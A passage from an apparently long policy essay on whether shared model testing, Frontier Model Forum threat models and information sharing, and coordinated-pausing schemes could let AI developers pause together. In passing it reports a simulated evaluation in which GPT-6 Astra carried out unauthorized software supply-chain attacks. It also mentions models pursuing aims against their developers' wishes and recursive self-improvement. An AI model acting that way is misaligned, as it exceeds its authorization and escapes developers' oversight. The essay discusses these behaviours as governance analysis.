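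Developers can learn more from these results than from companies' reports on their own models, partly because neither institute had a product to promote. If Anthropic and OpenAI had each announced that its model could take over a simulated network, the networks might have differed in difficulty, or one company might have allowed its model far more computing. UK AISI gave both models the same network and the same computing limit. For the Kimi K3 assessment, the institutes also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards.

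However, ten attempts per model is a small sample. GPT-5.5 succeeded three times and the newer Mythos Preview six. If the two models were equally able, their nine successes would be split at least this unevenly by chance about 37% of the time. The gap between Kimi K3's one success and the strongest model's seven is harder to attribute to chance, because equally able models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time.

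Comparisons between developers also depend on which version of a model is used. GPT-5.5 appears to have caught up with Anthropic when compared with the first version of Mythos Preview, but Anthropic could appear to be ahead when the newer version is used. UK AISI noted that later versions of the same model can change the institute's estimate of what the best models can do. A published score is therefore common knowledge only about the version tested, and the developer may already have a stronger one.

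TLO may also become less useful for comparing the leading models. UK AISI expects networks without defenders to become too easy to distinguish the strongest models. Its collection of shorter hacking tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, had nearly reached that point. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. When every leading model passes, developers know that their rivals' models have reached the level of the test, but not how far they exceed it.

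### Why passing the test does not settle the threshold

Completing TLO doesn't show that a model has crossed a developer's capability threshold. The simulated network has no defenders, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a route for the attack. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. In its later post, UK AISI said that its evidence did not show when AI would reach any particular capability threshold.

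Each developer also usually decides for itself whether a model has crossed its threshold. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research because it scored below Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, on every automated evaluation. Another developer could apply a different standard to the same kind of evidence.

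People disagreed in this way about Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the model dangerous enough to launch a program worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reported the skeptics' reply that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and had launched without leading to a catastrophe. Both sides could accept UK AISI's figures and still disagree about what they meant. Aumann's theorem does not rule this out, because the two sides may have started from different beliefs.

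### Where the path breaks

Government institutes don't publish all their results. In both 2024 rounds, UK AISI chose not to publish its biology findings, so the only published biology results were CAISI's. The most alarming results are some of the hardest to publish, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon could help an attacker. An institute could still announce that a model had passed a certain level, but rivals would not learn the details behind that finding.

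Under the June 2026 executive order, the threshold for a covered model is classified, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out. Developers who do not know the threshold cannot use it as a shared signal to stop, even if officials apply it to every company alike.

That month, US officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, also reportedly told CAISI to pause public reports of its results while the administration put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed this from a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources. People familiar with the matter expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

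Such a pause leaves the first three steps of the path in place and removes the fifth. Each developer can still learn about its own model, and the government can still compare them all, but the developers lose a public result that each knows the others have seen. NIST published the joint assessment of Kimi K3 about six weeks later, so the reported pause either did not cover everything or did not last. That assessment concerned a foreign company's model that was already public, and its written findings mostly refer to the American models as a group, without naming them.

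A dispute in September 2026 affected an earlier step, when a developer hands over its model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving UK AISI access to it, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* said this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. A spokesperson for Britain's Cabinet Office replied that UK AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release just the week before.

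For a while, UK AISI had early access to the newest model from only one of the two companies and therefore could not compare the two models before their release. This was at least public, so OpenAI could know that UK AISI had not vouched for the Mythos 5.1 results in advance.

The White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from UK AISI. It wanted an American review first because the developers were American companies, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), published on September 25. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute, which would put the Mythos 5.1 decision before the request became public. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки*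 (2026) instead reports that Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5.1 after the request. It also cites Politico's report that the companies did not object.

On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had already reversed the request and that American developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried Reuters' account of that story. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions. Sharing remains voluntary, so each company can still decide separately whether to share each release.

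UK AISI kept publishing during the dispute. On September 28, it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on the software supply chain (the outside code that other programs depend on) more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. Because the comparison was between OpenAI models, rivals could learn something about the new model but little about how that model compared with their own.

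If the pause on CAISI's reports still applied in September, CAISI could test American models but not publish its findings. Developers would then have had to rely on UK AISI for published results, and it might not have received the models in time to test them.

### Who ended up knowing what

The developers could all know the published scores from 2024 and, in 2026, that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot had completed TLO. They also had good reason to assume that their rivals knew, because government websites published the results, the press covered some of them, and the companies had an obvious interest in reading them. This comes close to the public event that Lewis described.

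Detailed findings on each company's safeguards stayed largely between that company and the institutes, apart from what the company chose to publish. So did UK AISI's 2024 biology results and any unreleased CAISI evaluations. Neither institute has publicly described telling two companies that their unreleased models had the same ability.

In both 2024 tests, and with Kimi K3, the scores were published only after the model was released. By then, a rival could no longer use them to decide whether to delay its own release on the condition that the other company also delayed its release.

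Mythos Preview was different, because Anthropic limited access to a small group of organizations and did not release a version to the public until June. UK AISI published its result in April, so other developers could learn that a model had this ability before it was widely available. Any rival that had privately received a TLO score for its own unreleased model could also compare that score with Mythos Preview's. Anthropic could not make the same comparison until UK AISI published the rival's score.

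## What do the Frontier Model Forum's common threat models add?

Developers who have all seen the same test result can still disagree about whether it is dangerous, and then only some of them have a reason to hold back. Suppose a shared tester asks groups of beginners to attempt a harmless laboratory exercise that stands in for a hard step in making a biological weapon. The success rate is 10% with the online resources of 2023, 28% with the best AI models already on the market, and 30% with a developer's new model.

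Real companies would interpret these invented numbers differently from one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) says that Anthropic's threshold compared an attacker who has the model with one who has the online resources of 2023. By that standard the new model adds 20 percentage points, which Anthropic could well call significant. The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains that Meta looked for "net new" outcomes, meaning outcomes that people could not already achieve with existing tools, including other frontier models. By that standard the new model adds 2 points, and Meta could reasonably conclude that little has changed.

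Both companies have read the figures correctly, but their threat models make different assumptions about what the attacker already has. Even if the tester announced the result to both together, making it common knowledge, only Anthropic would think the model had crossed a threshold.

### What the members agree on

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the FMF in July 2023, partly to narrow such differences. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members fund it through fees and have representatives on its board, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*.

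In its June 2025 report on risks and thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum found growing agreement on three kinds of extreme risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and autonomous behavior, such as an AI system pursuing aims that conflict with its developers' intentions. Every member's safety framework covered at least two of the three.

The frameworks also had a similar structure. Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer decides whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough to release the model or continue training it. So even if two members agree that both their models have crossed a threshold, each still has to judge whether its own safeguards are sufficient.

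For biology, the FMF reported in May 2025 that its members' thresholds were slight variations on one idea: the model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The members fully agreed only about low-skilled attackers, though several also had thresholds for models that help trained experts.

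The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) found two core thresholds for hacking. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps non-experts carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can carry out an entire attack without human help. Nearly every member also treated the discovery of zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker, as a major warning sign.

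The same report describes a procedure for building a threat model. A developer lists the steps of an attack, states the skills, tools and resources it assumes the attacker has, and picks out the most severe outcomes. It then identifies the steps where attackers currently get stuck and chooses tests that show whether a model would help with them. Two companies that did this could at least find out where they disagreed. In the example, Anthropic and Meta would learn that they differed mainly over the attacker's existing tools. But each company still chooses its own assumptions, so the FMF has given its members a common template more than common threat models.

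### Different wordings and no common number

The FMF's two 2025 publications show how much members' biological thresholds varied. The table gives the part of each threshold closest to the shared idea of helping non-experts.

| Developer | Who the model helps | Compared with | What it helps them do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | People who are not experts in the subject | Publicly available research and tools | Reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon |
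| Anthropic | People with a basic science or technical background | Online resources of 2023 | Obtain, produce or deploy a CBRN weapon |
| Google DeepMind | People with few resources | Not stated | Use scientific protocols in a way that substantially increases their ability to cause mass casualties |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Existing tools, including other frontier models | Succeed at complex chemical and biological work |
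| Microsoft ("High" level) | People with some scientific education | Current tools, including open-weight models | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat |
| OpenAI ("High" level) | Beginners with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Create a known biological or chemical threat |

The differences in the last column could lead the companies to different conclusions about the same model, even if they all used the same baseline. A model that helped a beginner make a known pathogen, but not spread it, could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Amazon's threshold.

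The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has not published a common numerical threshold, whether a test score, an amount of uplift or a probability of disaster. Members describe the uplift that matters as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the FMF acknowledges that each developer must judge what these words mean. It also says that one test is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that nobody yet knows exactly which combination of evidence would.

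Members often use different tests as well. The FMF's cyber report includes a partial list of nine public benchmarks that members had cited. Seven were cited by only one member each, and none by more than three. Even when two companies use the same hacking challenges, they may give their models different tools and prompts, which makes the scores hard to compare.

Shared testers can remove that last difference but not the differences in wording. In January 2026, Meta's first cyber threshold required a model to take over a corporate-scale network with best-practice protection, without human help. A model could reach OpenAI's High level by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Completing TLO, UK AISI's simulated attack on a network without defenders, provides evidence about both thresholds but doesn't establish whether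 a model has reached either. The Frontier Model Forum found limited agreement even on what counts as best practice in security.

### Fixed and moving baselines

The companies have reasons for choosing different baselines. A fixed baseline, such as the resources available in 2023, stops a model from looking harmless just because other models have become dangerous too. But a company that uses a fixed baseline may have to hold back a model that adds little to what attackers can already get elsewhere.

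A moving baseline avoids that problem but allows what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". In the example, 28% of beginners succeed with models already on the market. If each new model adds 2 percentage points, 48% will succeed after ten releases, although no single release has made much difference. Developers using this baseline could pass the point at which they would all have wanted to stop without any of them receiving a signal to do so.

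Some members' frameworks also let them change their safeguards in response to what rivals do. As of June 2025, OpenAI could adjust its requirements if another company had verifiably released a similarly capable system without comparable protections. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, confirm that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic could reconsider its safeguards if another developer had crossed or was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection. Google said its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them.

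These clauses fit the assurance game, although a company that wanted to release alone could have written the same words. They also show that sharing information could either strengthen or weaken safeguards. A company that learns a rival has strong safeguards has reason to keep its own, but if it learns the rival has none, the clauses may let it relax them. The FMF has suggested that developers could promise to match the industry's overall safety standards, and share enough about their safeguards, publicly or privately, for others to know what those standards are.

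In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) released the first version of a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that organizations might otherwise assess the same jailbreak differently. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, likens the scale to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for software flaws. The FMF is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings. The scale could help members compare failures of their safeguards, but it does not define when a model has become too capable to release.

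### The information-sharing agreement

In March 2025 all six members signed an agreement to share information about frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- *Vulnerabilities* are weaknesses in models or their safeguards, such as jailbreaks.
- *Threats* are attempts to break into or manipulate models, including information about who might be responsible.
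- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous action by a model.

The "capabilities of concern" category matters most for a coordinated pause, because a company could use it to tell its rivals that an unreleased model had crossed a threshold. Neither government institute has publicly described doing this.

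Members can voluntarily share findings in the three categories with one another through a confidential channel designed to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, from May 2026, limits recipients to nine uses of the information, including improving safeguards, designing evaluations, detecting misuse and informing internal safety policies. Delaying a release is not on the list. A company might decide to delay one under its internal policies, but the published terms do not require it to, or specify how other members should respond if it does.

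The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for biology and hacking prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes.

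The update does not list how many items members shared, which companies shared them, or how soon after discovery. It describes no case in which a company warned others about a capability, and mentions no duty to act on a warning. In May the FMF added that sharing had led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies, again without examples. The FMF could publish a count of warnings in each category without helping attackers. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether members mostly exchange jailbreaks or also warn one another about dangerous new abilities.

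### Does a warning become common knowledge?

The agreement is common knowledge among the members, since all six signed it and the FMF announced it publicly, but a warning sent under it may not be. If a company described a new capability at a meeting of all the members, with their decision-makers present, the warning would come close to common knowledge within the group. But the FMF has not said publicly whether every member receives every item, or whether recipients can see who else has received it. That visibility could decide whether companies feel able to rely on one another, as in Chwe's example of carbon copies and blind carbon copies.

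The FMF says it brings together the teams that work directly on technical solutions to the risks. Those teams may understand a warning best, but it also has to reach the executives who decide whether to release a model, and they need to know that their counterparts at other companies have heard it too.

Voluntary sharing also makes silence hard to interpret. Suppose Ash thinks there is a 50% chance that Birch's newest model has crossed a biological threshold, and a 50% chance that Birch would report a crossing if there were one. If Ash hears nothing, there is still a one-in-three chance that the model has crossed the threshold. If Birch always reported crossings, Ash could conclude from silence that there had been none.

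Birch could have commercial reasons for keeping quiet. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, notes that companies may consider it commercially sensitive to reveal how capable they expect a model to be, including whether it will approach a risk threshold, because competitors could learn about performance and costs. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models is easier to share, because everyone gains from fixing it. Members may therefore share a lot about attacks on their models and much less about how capable their next models will be.

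Some important developers are not FMF members. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), the FMF executive director's June 2026 testimony to Congress, listed the same six members, which did not include xAI or Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3. Even if members agreed completely about a danger, they could still expect an outsider to release a similar model.

The FMF planned to reduce this gap with a pilot in which companies outside the Forum would share information voluntarily, starting with other frontier developers. In May 2026 it was still working on this and exploring ways to share information with governments. Adding participants would include more of the developers whose decisions matter, but could also make companies more cautious about what they share.

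### From a warning to a pause

Even with these limits, the FMF does some of the work a coordinated pause would require. Companies can't agree to stop at a threshold until they describe it in the same terms, and the FMF's reports identify the terms they still need to settle. The FMF also supports tests that different companies can use. One is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. The AI Safety Fund, which the FMF's founding members helped pay for, supported its development.

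Developers can also use a confidential channel to share details that would be dangerous to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* (2025) describes a three-level scheme for biological safety test results, in which developers publish some information, share some only with trusted experts and keep the rest private. FMF members could share with one another the kind of biology finding that UK AISI left unpublished in 2024, without telling the public how to repeat it.

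The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has no published rule that a shared warning should lead to a pause. The closest requirement is in its *Membership* criteria, which say companies must show that they have internal safety review processes that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". A company can meet this requirement without ever delaying a model, and the requirement doesn't mention warnings from other members. One proposal would make pausing a condition of membership.

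The FMF's reasoning suggests an objection to such a rule. The FMF distinguishes information sharing, which is ongoing and usually voluntary, from incident reporting, in which a defined event normally creates an obligation to tell an authority. It argues that companies would share less if sharing could trigger an obligation to report. They might also share less if a warning could stop their own release, so a rule that relied on companies to report their own models could leave members with fewer warnings. A shared tester could supply the result instead, so the rule would not depend on companies reporting themselves.

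OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with two other members, Anthropic and Google, on a separate standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the body was modeled on FINRA, the private organization that regulates American brokers. FINRA can fine and expel firms, and it answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI companies, however, planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If the new body could penalize its members as FINRA does, it could make releasing a model alone less attractive, but only for the companies that joined.

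## How could a shared test result trigger a coordinated pause?

In September 2023, about a month before Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes, Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI published *Coordinated pausing*. The paper proposed that whenever a test showed that one developer's model had a sufficiently dangerous ability, that developer and its rivals would all stop certain work until they had dealt with the danger.

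Earlier that year, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had called on every AI lab to pause training for six months. It drew tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, attributes this to the labs' lack of confidence that others would follow. Under Alaga and Schuett's plan, a pause would start only after a worrying test result, and developers would know in advance what they were all supposed to do.

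### The five steps

In this scheme a model *fails* a test when it shows the dangerous ability. A model that completes a simulated attack has therefore failed.

1. *Testing.* The developer or an outside body tests each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. *Individual pause.* If a model fails, its developer stops training it and does not release it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to similar ones it has already released, and holds back related research papers.
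3. *Coordinated pause.* The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. *Investigation.* The developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed, and tries to make it safer. It also adds controls on how people can use it.
5. *Resumption.* Work restarts once the models meet a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the level that set off the pause.

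Alaga and Schuett argued that a pause should stop training as well as release, because more training would probably make the model more dangerous. The model could also do harm before release if the company uses it internally or leaks it, or if someone steals it. A pause would also give safety researchers time to study a model that poses a real danger. Alaga and Schuett conceded that no empirical evidence yet supported these benefits.

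A pause could also backfire. A developer that spent the pause improving its algorithms on small models might make a sudden leap once it could use its full computing power again. Some safety techniques also make models more capable, so safety work can't always continue while other progress stops. Chinese developers might also catch up during a pause. Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that a pause would be too short for that, but their argument is weaker now because the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed UK AISI's simulated network attack within four months of the first American model to do so.

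Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Deciding what counts as sufficient is difficult. The two researchers want the failure level to be very high, because a pause is so disruptive, yet low enough to catch every model that could cause severe harm. They don't propose a figure.

### Four ways to run it

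Public pressure, a contract between developers, contracts with one auditor, or a law could hold developers to the same five steps. Alaga and Schuett assign the main jobs as follows.

| Version | Who tests | Who tells the other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who lets work resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | The developer, by publishing the result | Nobody, though the public and whistleblowers can apply pressure | Each developer, for itself |
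| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | The shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator, with fines | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest version to start, but the one they like least. A developer that runs its own tests can, deliberately or not, run them in a way that keeps its model from failing. A pausing agreement adds penalties, but a developer could decide to carry on and pay the fine. A legal requirement could compel developers who would never sign a contract, and it is the only version that gives a democratic government a part in the decision. However, it would take the longest to set up, and developers could lobby to weaken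 it.

The FMF could run a variant of the pausing agreement. To be members, companies would have to tell the FMF when one of their models failed a test, and pause when the FMF reported that another member's model had failed. The FMF would relay these reports without running any tests itself. Alaga and Schuett urged the four founding members to adopt this rule, but the FMF's published membership criteria still require only internal reviews that may lead to a delay.

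### What a mutual auditor would do

In the third version, every developer signs a contract with the same outside auditor. Each developer agrees to:

- let the auditor test every frontier model it develops;
- pause the specified work if the auditor reports that one of its models has failed;
- allow the auditor to tell the other developers about the failure;
- pause if the auditor reports that another developer's model has failed;
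- restart only when the auditor gives permission.

The developers make no promises to one another, but each knows that its rivals have signed the same terms. Knowing this could do much to create common knowledge. If the auditor has to notify every developer, one that gets a warning can infer that its rivals got it too, even if the auditor calls each company separately. The contract also sets the response before anyone knows whose model will fail first.

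Alaga and Schuett consider the version with a single auditor close to the best balance between what would be good for society and what developers might accept. The auditor would run the same tests on every developer's models, with the same thresholds for failing and for resuming. An outsider is usually less biased than a company testing its own product. Because the auditor has access to the models, it can also check to some extent whether developers are complying.

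Alaga and Schuett also admit that developers may not want to give one auditor so much power. A pause could cost a company millions or even billions of dollars, so it would probably sign only if it trusted the auditor, found the tests objective enough, and saw its main competitors sign too. Some models might be so dangerous that pausing would not be enough. The tests also carry a risk, because an auditor who tries to bring out a dangerous behavior may succeed. They compare this to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it.

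Other auditors might also enter the market, since auditing can be profitable, and a developer would have reason to hire whichever firm was least likely to stop its work. Alaga and Schuett allow for several auditors, with a failure reported by any of them triggering the pause for everyone. But they accept that agreeing on a failure level would then be hard, because the auditors would use different tests. A developer that had fallen behind might even want its auditor to find a failure so that it could catch up, and the leading developer could want to trigger a pause to keep its rivals behind.

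A developer that lost months of revenue might also sue the auditor over its reasons for the pause or its refusal to end it. An auditor that feared such a lawsuit would have reason to find that a borderline model had narrowly passed. Felstead also sees an antitrust problem. Separate contracts with an auditor are easier to defend than a direct agreement between competitors, but one firm's failed test would still hold back another firm's products.

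Even an honest auditor could test a different version of a model from the one released, as happened when outside testers examined OpenAI's GPT-4. Alaga and Schuett suggest comparing the two versions' answers to a secret set of questions, or having the company that supplies the computing power check a digital fingerprint of the model's weights. Neither check would detect an ability that a model gained from an update after release, so the auditor would have to keep testing.

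### How the government institutes compare

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought that only ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR, could serve as a mutual auditor. UK AISI and CAISI have since tested models from more developers than ARC Evals had by then. They do the auditor's first job, but as publicly described they have few of its other powers.

| Function | Mutual auditor | UK AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|
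| Test competing developers' models | Every frontier model | Models that developers choose to submit, and models already on the market |
| Apply an agreed failure level | Yes | No published level that obliges developers to stop |
| Tell rivals about a failure | Yes, under the contracts | No publicly described right to do so before release |
| Stop work | Developers must pause when notified | No publicly described power; they can recommend changes |
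| Check that work has stopped | To some extent | No publicly described role |
| Lift a pause | Yes | No publicly described authority |

CAISI's 2026 agreements could contain undisclosed terms, which might bind the companies that signed them but would not reassure rivals who didn't know about them. The classified hacking threshold that the White House ordered could serve as a common failure level only if developers knew what it was and had to stop when their models reached it.

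The institutes' access is also less secure than an auditor's would be. Anthropic had previously chosen to have UK AISI do testing, but chose not to for Mythos 5.1. Under a mutual auditor contract, releasing the model without the auditor's testing would have broken the contract.

Testing before release can also come too late, because a developer could submit every model for testing and still use a dangerous one internally for months before its release. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports a March survey of 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic did not announce the model until April 7, so its researchers were using it at least a week earlier. Testing late matters most for abilities that are dangerous inside a company, such as automating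 AI research.

Outside evaluators who work inside a company could reduce this gap. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November 2026.

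Other companies have made looser promises. As Hiscott and Hendrycks report, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. In *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, Kanchwala (2026) says the accord commits them to internal monitoring and external reviews but creates no legally binding rules. If the same evaluators worked inside several companies, they might notice a dangerous ability appearing in the companies' unreleased models. They would still need permission to tell each company about the others.

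### One case, from failure to resumption

Suppose Ash, Birch and a third developer, Cedar, all submit models to the same government institute. The institute runs an uplift study of Ash's new model, using a simulated biological attack of a kind the Frontier Model Forum has described. In this invented case, 10% of beginners succeed without the model and 40% succeed with it.

On March 1, the institute gives Ash the result. There is no agreed level at which a model fails, so Ash has to decide whether an increase of 30 percentage points is "significant" under its own safety framework. Ash decides that it is, stops training the model and postpones an April launch. Neither institute has a publicly described power to overrule Ash if it decides otherwise.

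**March 5.** Birch and Cedar still don't know about the result. The institute has no publicly described right to tell them, and no published rule requires Ash to. If all three companies belong to the FMF, Ash can tell the other two through the FMF's confidential channel. Ash does so and calls a meeting so that each company can see that the others have heard.

**March 8.** Birch and Cedar have to work out which of their models are similar to Ash's. Alaga and Schuett mention architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible criteria but leave the choice open. It could make all the difference:

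| Model | Computing power used in training (Ash = 100) | Beginners who succeed with its help |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 100 | 40% |
| Birch | 40 | 36% |
| Cedar | 90 | 12% |

If "similar" means within 20% of Ash's computing power, Cedar pauses while Birch carries on with the more dangerous model. Defining it as a success rate above 30% would make Birch pause instead, which fits the danger better, but on March 8 nobody has tested the other two models, and tests with human volunteers take time. A cautious contract could make every developer of a frontier model pause until it has a test result, but Cedar would then lose several weeks over a model that turns out to be fairly harmless.

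**March 10.** Birch and Cedar both agree to pause, but today's arrangements don't define what a pause covers. Birch stops training its model but lets its staff keep using it. Cedar withdraws an older model from the market and keeps training the new one. Each could claim to be holding back. Nobody is responsible for checking, and neither company can see what the other is doing on its computers.

**April 20.** Ash has found that the ability came largely from a set of virology papers in the training data. It retrains the model to remove much of that knowledge and adds a filter that blocks dangerous requests. In a new test, 14% of beginners succeed with the model's help. The institute also tries for two weeks to break the filter and fails.

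Ash would like to restart, but there is no agreed safety threshold, so nobody can say whether 14% is low enough. Cedar's result has come in at 12%, and Cedar wants to resume immediately. Birch, at 36%, has fixed nothing and is afraid of being left behind. Alaga and Schuett expected that, without a commitment, the other developers would probably want to restart before the one whose model had failed. Under their third version, the auditor would decide, and could let Cedar resume, ask Ash for a harder and more varied set of tests, and keep Birch's model on hold. Under today's arrangements, each company decides for itself, and if Birch restarts early, Ash and Cedar may regret having waited.

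### Common safeguards without a pause

The same test result could instead trigger safeguards that the developers had agreed on in advance. Suppose the three companies promise that any model with a success rate above 30% will be available only to approved customers, with monitoring, and that they will not publish its weights. Ash could then launch in March under these restrictions rather than postpone. Birch would have to follow the same rule, while Cedar could release its model normally.

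Alaga and Schuett include most of these measures in their scheme, such as releasing a model in stages, keeping it on the developer's servers, limiting who can use it and for what, and cutting off its internet access. They place these controls during or after a pause, but a developer that already had them working might not need the pause.

A developer should usually lose less by adding safeguards than by stopping. In the assurance game, a developer had to be two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back too, because it would lose 2 by holding back alone and gain only 1 if both did. If it would lose only 0.5 by restricting access alone and still gain 1 if both did, it would need to be only one-third sure. A rule restricting access would also be easier to check than a pause, because a tester or a rival can see whether an ordinary customer can buy access.

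The main difficulty is knowing whether the safeguards work. UK AISI and CAISI have experience in breaking them, and the FMF's scale for rating jailbreaks could help developers compare the results, but the companies would still have to agree on how much resistance is enough. Restricting customers' access also does nothing about staff who use a dangerous model inside the company, or about a model that might act against its developer's wishes. The developer would have to restrict internal use or stop training to address those dangers. Alaga and Schuett say that participants should not publish the weights of frontier models, because a developer can't control who uses them after publication.

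Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 without any agreement that its rivals would do the same.

### Anthropic's conditions for a pause

The main proposals of 2026 came from the companies and dealt with a broader danger than one failed test. Anthropic's June essay was about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic said this had not happened yet, but that by May its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase.

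Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. It expected to slow or pause its own work if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thought a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

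A mutual auditor could do those last three jobs for the companies that signed its contracts. Verification is harder. Anthropic pointed out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer who continued in secret could take the lead. An auditor can inspect the models it has been told about, but may not know about another in a different data center. Anthropic cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missiles, as evidence that verification can work, but added that such verification systems had taken decades to build. Anthropic could pause alone immediately, but thought this would mostly change which company was in front.

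Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since emphasized slowing down over stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. In his November sequel, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He proposed laws that would require testing and evaluators inside companies and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

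A rival that read the June and November essays together might reasonably wonder whether Anthropic would join a pause if the conditions were met.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Alaga and Schuett raise a similar worry, that a leading developer could use pauses to protect its position. This would be harder to do if an independent tester applied a fixed failure level than if the companies negotiated the pace themselves.

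### OpenAI's limits and Kaplan's objections

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on the limits, revise them over time, and pass each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards.

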